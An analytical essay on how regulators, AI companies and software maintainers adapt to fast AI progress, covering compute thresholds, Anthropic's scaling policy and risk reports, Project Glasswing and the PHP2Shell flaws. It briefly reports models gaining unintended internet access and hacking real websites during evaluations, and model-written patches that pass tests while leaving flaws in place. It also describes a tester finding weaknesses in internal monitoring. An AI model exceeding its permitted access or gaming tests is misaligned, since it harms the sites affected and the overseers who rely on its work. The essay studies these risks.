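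Both problems appeared within about a year of the agreement becoming law. A Commission spokesperson told Out-Law, a legal news service, that large numbers of models had probably passed the threshold, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown that developers could reach frontier capabilities with less computation. No single threshold fixes both problems, because a higher one, such as California's 10^26, excludes more of the weaker models but also misses more of the efficient ones.

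*Article 51* requires the European Commission to update the threshold when technological progress makes that necessary, although *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance* wrongly criticises the EU for providing no way to do so. The Commission can change the number through a delegated act, a secondary rule that takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. It can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. The official text still gives the number as 10^25, so the power to update it has not yet led to a change.

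The provisions that rely on outside standards have worked less well so far. Legislators had to postpone the high-risk rules because the standards they depended on did not exist. The threshold may be crude, but developers could use it as soon as the duties for general-purpose models applied. An open-ended requirement may stay relevant for longer, but it can also take longer to become usable.

Broad principles can also need revision. The AI Act originally defined "safety component" so loosely that it risked classifying too many products as high-risk, and legislators narrowed the definition in 2026. The Commerce Department's broad export powers applied to a technology lawmakers had not imagined, but using them led to a lawsuit over the meaning of "export".

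The new ban on sexual images is a more promising design. A developer whose system could foreseeably produce such images must have "reasonable and adequate" safeguards, and the drafters explain that adequate safeguards keep up with the state of the art and demonstrably work. The required protection therefore rises as safeguards improve, without another amendment. Developers cannot be certain in advance that they comply, but they do not have to wait for a standards body. The same approach could work for dangerous capabilities if regulators had enough expertise to judge the state of the art. A computation threshold could still determine which developers they examine first.

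## How fast AI companies' own safeguards adapt

California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but each company writes its own framework and can revise it. A company can change its rules in a day, without the votes and grace periods that slow a legislature, and its staff see a new model before any regulator does. Company safety teams should therefore be able to adapt faster than any other institution that oversees AI.

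### How a safety framework works

A framework names a dangerous ability, describes how the company will test for it, and sets out the safeguards required when a model has it. For example, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons. For these models, Anthropic promises to protect the weights against theft and to use classifiers, which are programs that block dangerous requests and answers.

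Safeguards take time to build, so a company that waits until a model reaches the threshold will start too late. Its tests have to trigger the work at some lower level of capability. The gap between that level and the threshold is the warning margin, and it has to be wide enough to cover the progress models make before the next test and while the safeguards are being built. Setting a margin therefore means guessing how fast models will improve.

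The first frameworks scheduled tests by growth in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra computation. In September 2023 Anthropic committed to testing its models whenever effective compute had grown fourfold, and every three months to catch gains from better tools and fine-tuning (further training of a finished model). It aimed for a sixfold warning margin, wider than the fourfold interval between tests. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, called for tests after every doubling of effective compute. Google DeepMind's, from May 2024, aimed for tests after every sixfold increase.

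### A margin that fails at twice the pace

Anthropic's current policy gives an example of what doubling the rate of progress means. If companies normally use three times as much computation each year and algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute grows ninefold a year. At double the rate, two years' progress happens in one, so effective compute grows 81-fold (9 × 9).

Suppose a company tests its models every six months and sets the alarm at a sixth of the effective compute it associates with the threshold. In the worst case, its best model is just below the alarm on the day of a test.

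| | Old pace (9-fold a year) | Double pace (81-fold a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Growth between two tests | 3-fold | 9-fold |
| Time to cross the sixfold margin | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |
| Time for safeguards after the next test | 3.8 months | None |

At the old pace, the company's next test gives almost four months' warning before the model crosses the threshold, but at double the pace, the model crosses it about five weeks before that test.

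Even if the company tested twice as often, every three months, it would have less than two months to prepare its safeguards. To get back the original 3.8 months, it would have to test about every five weeks.

Anthropic's 2023 rule handled part of this problem by tying tests to growth in effective compute, so faster growth also brought the next test forward. A fourfold increase, which triggered a test, takes 7.6 months at the old pace and 3.8 months at double that pace, so no model could cross a sixfold margin untested at either pace. The time between the test and the threshold would still halve, from 2.2 months to 1.1, so engineers would need to build safeguards twice as fast.

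A single jump can also exceed a margin. Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of trend on Anthropic's own index. If a jump of that size came between two tests six months apart, and progress otherwise continued at the old pace, the company would see about 11 months of progress between tests, more than the 9.8 months its margin covers.

### The rules now in force

Anthropic now reports on risk mainly on a schedule. Every three to six months, it publishes a risk report covering its models as of a date up to 30 days earlier. It also promises a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. For a model used only internally, that analysis is due within 30 days of Anthropic determining that the model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

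These extra analyses cover much of what a fixed calendar would miss. However, the 30 days start only when Anthropic recognises the greater risk. Anthropic also says it cannot yet specify in advance which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold. Outsiders therefore can no longer check a stated margin against the pace of progress, as they could in 2023.

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework has two capability levels. A model with "High" capability needs safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. Google DeepMind defines critical capability levels and uses tests that should give warning before a model reaches one.

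Anthropic and OpenAI set different thresholds for automated AI research. Anthropic's is a doubling of the rate of progress. OpenAI's 2025 framework reserved "Critical" for a model that surpassed human research scientists or that delivered a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A speed-up could therefore cross Anthropic's threshold and still be far below OpenAI's.

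### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

A model can cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research in two ways. It could fully replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers, at no more than about five times their cost. Or there could be "dramatic acceleration", which has these conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects progress at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and double the fastest rate it has sustained without such help for at least three model generations.
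- It is plausible that the automation of research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.
- If the trend continued, progress would probably accelerate further.

The doubling refers to the company's progress, not to its researchers' productivity, which would have to rise much further.

The August 2026 risk report covered Anthropic's models as of July 15. It concluded that the company had not yet reached the threshold, but SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic was "less confident in this assessment" than before. According to Brinsa, Anthropic thought its private estimate of just below two was more likely to be too high than too low, which gives some basis for its conclusion. METR, which had seen the private version, suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

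Anthropic also argued that crossing the threshold would not itself be dangerous. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* quotes the company describing the doubling as "a potential early warning". Anthropic most fears a feedback loop that multiplies effective compute by between a thousand and ten billion within a year.

The lower end of that range is closer to the threshold than it looks. If normal progress is ninefold a year, as in the policy's example, a thousandfold increase in a year is about 3.1 times the normal pace, and a ten-billionfold increase is about 10.5 times. A threshold of double the normal pace therefore gives ample warning of a ten-billionfold increase but much less of a thousandfold one, especially as METR would not have been surprised if the true speed-up in October had already been 3.

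Anthropic's published estimates rose during the autumn. Mowshowitz reports an estimate of at least 1.5 in the late-September safety report for Claude Opus 5.5, and about 1.7, not far below METR's 1.9, in the report for a Haiku model.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agrees with the August report that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low. But it finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold in July.

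That same week, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra argued from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already met it.

The policy's wording favours Cotra more than the August report's conclusion suggests. Anthropic only has to expect a doubling, not observe one, and to find it plausible, not proven, that AI is the cause. A company that says it may imminently meet the threshold is close to expecting it. The main argument for Anthropic is that the doubling itself is uncertain, partly because the company's earlier progress may have been unusually slow.

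No measurement available in 2026 could distinguish a 1.9-fold speed-up from a 2.1-fold one. That would be a serious problem if crossing the threshold triggered a penalty. But an early warning is meant to come before anyone is sure, so a company has good reason to start acting once it finds a crossing plausible.

### What crossing the threshold would require

Under the current policy, Anthropic does not have to stop developing or releasing models when one crosses the threshold. If a risk report covers a model that has crossed it and omits information that outside researchers would need to judge the risk, Anthropic must have at least one external reviewer examine the full version. Anthropic will ask for public comments within 30 days.

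Anthropic also plans to complete several safeguards by then. It intends to run ambitious research projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers. It wants to log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for threats from staff or the models. It also plans to test its models' alignment systematically and to have an internal team that is better at finding ways around its safeguards than the outsiders in its bug bounty programme.

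Some of this work is slow. Anthropic announced in April that it had launched the security projects. In a later update on its safety goals, the company doubted that isolated computer networks would be feasible within one to two years, when it thinks powerful AI may arrive. After reading the August report, Mowshowitz judged that Anthropic was not close to completing the list, and that the list would be insufficient anyway.

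This is the same lag as in the worked example. Anthropic put the speed-up below two in a risk report, and less than three months later said in a filing that it might imminently meet the threshold. Some of the safeguards take a year or more. Anthropic would have had time to prepare if it could have seen the doubling coming in 2025, but it recognised it in the autumn of 2026, when too little time was left.

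### Tests that models outgrow

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that in February 2026, most of Anthropic's tests of whether a model could automate research were already too easy for Claude Opus 4.6. The company therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, from which it concluded that the risk was very low.

METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. The survey was small, its questions were too coarse, and people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone. It agreed because it had since found in its own tests that the model could not do such research, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field.

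This review was already out of date when METR published it on May 8, because it did not cover the more capable Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced a month earlier.

The remaining tests then became too easy for Mythos Preview. According to *Section 2*, an online digest of the model's safety report, the model beat top human performance on every task in the automated research suite. In one task it made code run 399 times as fast, compared with 190 times for Opus 4.6. Anthropic still concluded that the model could not replace its researchers, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

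By August Anthropic had a harder test, CoBench, in which the model has to find the root causes of real problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. Anthropic estimates that a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and an unreleased model that the report calls Model 2 scored 62.8%.

Three more gains like the one from Mythos Preview to Model 2 would bring the score to about 87%, so this test might not stay useful for long either. That gain is probably somewhat exaggerated, though, because Anthropic had removed the problems that Mythos Preview could reliably solve, which lowers that model's score more than any other's. The 85% mark is an estimate, since nobody has yet tested a model that can replace the staff.

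As tests saturate, a company relies more on judgment, and judging a new model takes time. A test that a model clearly fails can show in an afternoon that it lacks the capability being tested. METR took eleven weeks to examine interviews, surveys and internal records, and its estimates still covered a wide range.

### Little time to test, and little time to notice

METR rarely gets eleven weeks to evaluate a model. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had access to the model for ten business days before release. It ran a few of its own tests and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, though METR approved the final text. The outside auditors that companies promised to hire under the White House Accord may face the same time constraint if they have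 to report before each release.

Models that a company uses only internally get even less scrutiny. Anthropic reviews such a model before it goes into wide use, but the review is much shorter than the one before a public release and relies mostly on tests of earlier, partly trained versions. As a precaution, however, the company first used Model 2 only in places with better controls. An internal model can help train its successor and write the company's code, so this early period may matter as much as the public release.

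Anthropic monitors how its staff use the models. In the summer of 2026, it used the older Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8 to check records of the work, and employees read roughly 50 of the most worrying cases a week. This monitoring does not cover all use, and a METR staff member who tried to get past it found several new weaknesses, though none as severe as those Anthropic already knew about.

Even an AI company can be slow to notice when its own safeguards fail. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's models had unintended internet access in 141,006 evaluation runs, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic discovered this only in a large review of old records, which it began after similar trouble at OpenAI. Although the company already had all the information it needed and could change its rules overnight, it could not respond until someone checked the records.

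### Is a revised framework adaptation or retreat?

Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them after February 23, 2026. No legislature can revise its laws that quickly. But a company whose safeguards fall short of its policy can close the gap by weakening the policy's requirements instead of improving the safeguards, and that doesn't make anyone safer.

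The most disputed revision is version 3.0, from February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Version 3.0 no longer commits Anthropic to pause unilaterally. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry.

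Anthropic argues that the total risk depends on every developer. If one company pauses while others continue with weaker protections, it says, the least careful companies will set the pace, and the one that paused will lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic concedes that this has not happened yet but considers it likely enough to prepare for. In April 2025, OpenAI similarly reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

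Supporters also see the change as correcting an early mistake. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the new version, points out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might abandon key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated for the changes, thinks specific commitments were the wrong strategy and prefers ambitious public goals. In 2023 Anthropic had to choose safeguards for models nobody had seen, and a company that cannot correct such guesses will end up following rules that no longer fit.

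Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says the change abandons a promise not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous. He thinks the value of a commitment lies in the cases where it is hard to keep, and that a company in a hurry to release a model will find reasons to discount a threshold. He expects any leading developer whose model crosses a threshold in a seemingly harmless way to change the threshold or ignore the result. He accepts that companies must sometimes relax their rules, since nobody would write strict ones otherwise, but wants a much higher bar for doing so when a decision is pending.

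Anthropic reworded its acceleration threshold in April 2026 and said the change was a clarification that did not significantly alter the policy. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes since the February report. The new definition is an improvement because it is more precise, and it was precise enough for Cotra to use against the company. But outsiders cannot easily tell a clarification from a convenient change when a company redefines a threshold it is approaching.

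Some of the 2026 revisions are clearly adaptations. The risk reports and the rules on external review help people notice problems sooner. Mowshowitz, who was sceptical of the reports at first, now credits Anthropic with revealing a lot of alarming information it did not have to disclose.

Dropping the pause is harder to defend as adaptation. In the worked example, a company whose warning margin fails could still stop training until its safeguards caught up. A pause is the only response that works at any pace of progress, because it does not depend on finishing the safeguards in time. Anthropic's collective argument may justify dropping the pause, but doing so leaves the company more exposed than it was in 2023 if it misjudges the pace of progress.

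Anthropic has kept a narrower commitment to delay development if it has, or is about to have, a model that crosses the threshold for automated research and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one too. The second condition would be hard to meet, since OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly level with Claude Fable 5.2 in November. Anthropic also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but the company would decide at the time whether to do so.

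California's SB 53 does little to stop large AI developers from weakening their safeguards. The state can penalise a large developer for breaking its own framework, but the developer can weaken the framework first if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change.

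## How fast society adapts: software security and slower cases

If a company's safeguards are not ready, it can still hold a model back, which gives everyone else time to prepare. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at hacking. The aftermath is the best-measured case so far of society responding to a jump in AI ability, because software security leaves dated records, while schools and law firms keep no such records of how they cope with AI. A software flaw that becomes public normally gets a number in a shared catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), and security firms keep lists of the flaws that attackers have used.

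### Why Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview

To break into a computer through its software, an attacker has to find a flaw, meaning a mistake that makes a program unsafe, and then exploit it by turning it into a working attack. In its April 7, 2026 announcement, *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic wrote that AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled people at both. Its model Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in an operating system known for its security. Automated tests had missed another, despite running the same line of code five million times.

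Anthropic expected other developers to reach this level soon, and it had no safeguards it trusted to prevent misuse. It therefore gave the model only to organisations that could use it to repair software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The eleven launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

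On June 2, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). A week later it publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards. The first partners therefore had a head start of at least nine weeks, while the newcomers had about one week.

### How far ahead of trend it was

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which test exploitation, into an index similar to the ECI. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The jump was clearer in hacking than on the general indices, where Mythos Preview was at most five months ahead.

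Sceptics had pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several tests and that its release caused no disaster. Epoch AI found that some of these comparisons used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and others used benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also describes a step up, in a field where models were already improving rapidly. But the journalist Quinn reported that the institute could not tell whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

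It is less clear that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at finding flaws. At 21 notable organisations, disclosures of serious flaws were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing also paid for far more searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited data-transfer tool whose maintainers had already used several AI scanners. Epoch AI suspects that the practical gain came more from fewer false alarms and better judgment of how serious a flaw is, which saves time for the people who check the results.

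Maintainers leave some flaws unfixed because they assume nobody can exploit them, so a model that improves only at exploitation can still cause trouble.

### Finding, fixing and installing

The three parts of an institution's adaptation time (noticing, deciding and taking effect) have close equivalents in software security. Someone has to find and confirm a flaw, the maintainers have to write a fix, and everyone who runs the software has to install it.

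Organisations began finding software flaws much faster. In *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI researcher Luke Emberson counted about 1,500 serious flaws disclosed by the 21 organisations in June, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos Preview. The French technology site Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) that the number of flaws recorded that year had passed 100,000 by mid-November. VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, attributes most of the increase to AI.

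Companies that employ their own engineers also fixed flaws much faster. Anthropic's May 22 update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026), from Krebs on Security, reports that Microsoft fixed more flaws in October than in any earlier full year.

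Open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse, had more difficulty. Banks and governments depend on it, but volunteers maintain much of it. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws that its models have found in such software. On November 2 it stood as follows:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
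| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 629 |
| Fix installed by users | Unknown |

People had checked about a sixth of the suspected flaws, and maintainers had fixed about an eighth of those reported to them. Anthropic calls human review the rate-limiting step. It sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without an outside check, sometimes at their request, so maintainers had to do the checking as well as write the fixes.

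VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes, and Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, compares these with another 4,866 flaws that Anthropic had reported. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, found that the 217 and the 629 both come from Anthropic. The 217 are the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while the 629 include every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report. The larger number is the better measure of repairs. Neither includes what partners such as Microsoft quietly fixed in their own products, so the ledger is a poor guide to Project Glasswing as a whole.

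The choice of count matters even more for the trend. VulnCheck found only 15 additional fixes between early September and early November, while Anthropic added almost 12,000 suspected flaws. But the broader count rose by 208 from its September figure of 421, which Garrity (2026) gives in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*.

That is still slow. At about 100 fixes a month, maintainers would need about three and a half years to clear the 4,458 outstanding reports, even if no more arrived. This estimate overstates the work, because some reports need no fix. Of 34 published reports to curl, the maintainers rejected 19 as not security flaws and rated six as minor, and nine are still waiting.

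The backlog also differs from the lag of the birds or of the invented regulator, which settles because a wider gap produces faster correction, whereas more reports do not bring in more volunteers. The PHP Foundation, which maintains a programming language used by most websites, told Reuters that reports were rising while the number of contributors stayed about the same. If capacity is fixed, a backlog keeps growing for as long as reports come in faster than people can handle them. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Since October 26, curl has required people to report minor and moderate flaws publicly instead of confidentially, because of what its maintainers call an "avalanche" of reports.

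AI could increase this capacity by writing the fixes, but so far it is worse at fixing flaws than at finding them. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious, complex flaws under a range of conditions. Few of the fixes closed every known route of attack without changing how the program worked. The models often blocked only some routes, or added a check that passed the tests but left the cause in place. This was a hard test, though, and Anthropic reports that companies used an older Claude model to fix more than 2,100 flaws in their own code within three weeks. That count may include incomplete fixes.

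Organisations were slow to install fixes even before the flood of 2026. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) summarises a large yearly study of data breaches, which found that the median time to install a fix rose from 32 days to 43. In 31% of the breaches, attackers got in by exploiting a software flaw, the most common route. The study probably covers a period before Mythos Preview, so the flood probably didn't cause the slowdown, though it may have made it worse. For the most dangerous flaws, the US cybersecurity agency now recommends installing fixes in as little as three days.

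The slowest step depends on who maintains the software. In open-source projects, it is confirming and fixing flaws. For products from companies such as Microsoft, it is installing the fixes. Each of October's 1,400 fixes protects only the customers who have installed it. Until customers install a fix, publishing it can even increase the danger, because attackers can use it to find the flaw.

### The PHP emergency

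On October 21, 2026, the maintainers of PHP, the language behind about 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws nicknamed PHP2Shell. The flaws had been in the code for more than a decade. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) explains that researchers found bugs in 2024 that nobody could exploit, so the maintainers did not fix them. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) also reports that a small team of maintainers knew of the problem. In 2026, a security team called Calif built working attacks with the help of AI.

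Holding back Mythos Preview could not have prevented this, because the audits used models from OpenAI and Google, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (2026). Anthropic's restriction provided extra time only until other companies' models became good enough.

The researchers told the PHP Foundation privately, and the foundation spent several months getting fixes to the largest web hosts before publishing them. The secret largely held, but *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempted attacks to October 17, four days before the release, and reports that mass activity began soon after the release. *PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026) describes a worldwide rush to install the fixes. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

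By October 22 the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts to exploit PHP2Shell. Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*, reported that German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of no successful ones, though Japanese banks had gone offline. A few days later, SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported the first confirmed successes, against decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable.

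In December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted. The lack of mass attacks does not settle this, since the precautions may have prevented them. Whittaker attributes the lack of attacks to the coordinated release but also to luck, because the flaws were hard to exploit.

Two flaws in WordPress, the popular website software, were much easier to exploit. Combining them gave an anonymous attacker full control of a standard installation. WordPress released fixes on July 17, and CybelAngel's *4 Things we Learned About WP2Shell This Week* (2026) reports confirmed attacks three days later. By August, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Critical WordPress vulnerabilities drive active global exploitation* (2026) warned of attacks around the world. If a typical organisation takes 43 days to install a fix, attackers had about forty days while most servers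 were still vulnerable. PHP's good outcome in October therefore depended on a head start for the big hosts and on flaws that were hard to exploit, so it is weak evidence that society can install fixes quickly.

Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* notes that PHP 8.1 and older versions will not get an official fix, so owners of servers running them have to upgrade or find another form of protection.

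### Did defenders absorb the step?

Optimists can point out that no wave of destructive attacks followed Mythos Preview, Claude Fable 5 or the PHP flaws. The most thorough count, *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), found that attackers began exploiting 495 flaws in the first half of 2026, 10% more than in the previous six months, while the number of published flaws grew by 45%. About 200 flaws came under attack within a month of publication, much the same as before. Of 1,061 flaws found with the help of AI, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%, close to the rate for flaws in general. By November, they had exploited only two of the 442 that VulnCheck traces to Anthropic.

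Garrity concludes that the danger has so far been "real but modest" and that access to better models will probably help defenders more than attackers. VulnCheck has a commercial interest in how people judge competing sources of data on software flaws, but its figures are public, so other researchers can check them.

On the pessimistic reading, the backlog is a lag whose harm has not yet appeared. Similarly, a bird population can keep its numbers up for decades while its lag grows, even when its environment is changing faster than the critical rate. Three features of the data support this reading.

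Timing matters most, because the half-year count ended on June 30, three weeks after the public first got a model of the same class as Mythos Preview, so it mostly covers attackers who didn't have one. Attacks also take time to appear. The median time from when a flaw was published to when it was first known to be exploited was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025, and many of the flaws published in the autumn had not been public that long by early December.

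The steady share of exploited flaws is also little reassurance, because the same share of a much larger number means more attacks. Garrity's ratio of newly exploited to newly published flaws was 1.4% in the first half of 2026, down from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023, and Clubic still put it near 1.4% in November. The count for the first half implies about 35,000 published flaws, which leaves some 65,000 for the next four and a half months. If attackers exploited 1.4% of those too, they began to exploit about 900 more flaws, at well over twice the earlier monthly rate. The November figure may just repeat the half-year one, in which case the share for the autumn is not yet known.

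Third, other people are finding the same flaws. The ledger listed two duplicates in September and 1,670 in November. Most of the people who found these flaws first were probably defenders, which is good for security, but if two defenders can find a flaw independently, an attacker can find it too.

The optimistic reading fits the large companies well, since they found and fixed flaws at a pace nobody had managed before. For open-source projects and for servers that rarely get updates, the pessimistic one is more convincing. Four kinds of data would help to decide between them:

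- The number of exploited flaws, grouped by the month of publication and followed for at least a year. A share can stay flat while attacks double, and recent months always look safer than they are. If defenders absorbed the step, the groups from mid-2026 should level off at about the same number as older ones.
- The proportion of machines that have installed each fix after a week, a month and a year. Censys tracks this for PHP, but few other programs have a public count.
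- How often attackers use a flaw that a defender has found but nobody has fixed. Anthropic's ledger makes this possible to measure, because it records a dated digital fingerprint of each flaw before the details come out. Researchers can later check whether an attack fell between the two dates.
- The damage from attacks. A single flaw in a hospital's records system may matter more than a hundred in obscure programs, and a count of flaws treats them all alike.

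### A slower case: call centres

Customer service has changed much more slowly than software security, even though it seems an obvious job for a chatbot. Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026) that call-centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, a fall of less than 2% a year. In a shorter period, AI went from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Fable 5.2, a gain of 44 points on the ECI.

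The decline began in rich countries and ended more than a decade of growth. It coincided with the spread of AI chatbots, but that does not prove the chatbots caused it. In the Philippines, where call centres are a major employer, the industry association counted about 60,000 more workers in 2025 across contact centres and related office services, according to the Straits Times article *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (2026).

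A slow decline gives people time to adjust, because some workers leave anyway and companies can shrink by not replacing them. Even so, in the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, half of the workers who moved on found other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay. A government can still pay for retraining if it notices the trend two years late, but a company that waits two years to install a security fix may lose its customers' data long before then.

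### Does adoption set the pace?

Narayanan and Kapoor offer a general explanation for this slowness in *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption, when people and organisations change how they work. Adoption is the slowest because it requires new habits, new procedures and sometimes new laws. They give the example of factories, which gained little from electricity for decades after the first power stations opened because owners had to redesign buildings and production lines around electric motors. If AI follows the same course, even a large jump in capability will affect society gradually, and institutions will have years to respond.

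Call centres fit this account. A company that wants AI to handle complaints has to connect it to its billing system, decide which refunds it may grant and work out who is responsible for its mistakes. A new model that scores ten points higher on the ECI does not speed up any of this. But the evidence is also compatible with chatbots still being too unreliable for the harder calls, just as the models in Hong's tests fell short of an employee. In that case capability is still the limit, and employment could fall much faster once models are reliable enough. Separating the two explanations would require comparing companies that use the same model to see whether those with simpler systems and fewer rules cut jobs sooner.

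The argument fits hacking less well. A criminal who gets access to a better model can use it the same day, without a procurement process, a works council or any concern about liability, and the victim does not have to adopt anything for the attack to work. Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning allows for slow adoption among attackers too, and the flat number of early attacks in the first half of 2026 is some evidence of this. Criminals may lack the skill to use new tools, or they may earn enough with old ones. But these limits apply to particular groups, and one capable group that starts using the new tools can attack thousands of organisations.

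Defenders, by contrast, face the delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. A hospital has to test a fix before installing it on machines that keep patients alive, and a small business may not know that its website runs on PHP. Slow adoption protects people in customer service because it spreads a jump in capability over many years, but it leaves them exposed in software security because attackers can use the new capability while the hospital is still testing the fix.

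## Ways to slow the change or adapt faster

A hospital that is still testing a fix is safer if attackers get the new capability later or if it finishes testing sooner. Proposals for AI oversight likewise aim to slow the change or speed up the response. For the hypothetical regulator, halving the speed of AI progress shrinks the settled gap as much as doubling the speed of its corrections. The regulator can also prepare staff, powers and plans in advance so that a wider gap does less harm.

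### The calls to slow down

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". By the next day it had over 1,200 signatures, some from senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*), but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown. OpenAI endorsed the letter. Mowshowitz argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that without such groundwork, governments would have to slow AI by much worse means.

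The companies want government help because each would lose ground if it slowed down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this problem to the prisoner's dilemma. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, rejects the companies' reasoning. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Sacks told the companies to go ahead and stop pretending they needed permission, according to *AIPolitics 29* (Saunders, 2026). But *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) points out that some agreements between competitors are legally difficult without government support.

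Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He now believes an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. In the eleven weeks after his essay, the companies signed the White House Accord, but no new law followed, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026).

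### A waiting period for AI research

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 30, 2026) outlines legislation for the most advanced developers. These developers would have to assess a model's risks whenever they began to train it or use it internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the model, and the government could block risky training as well as releases. Evaluators would work inside the companies.

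The newest element is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could be used to help make future models more capable. A qualified agency could extend it. The wait could slow the feedback loop in which better AI speeds up AI research, because researchers would always be working with somewhat older AI.

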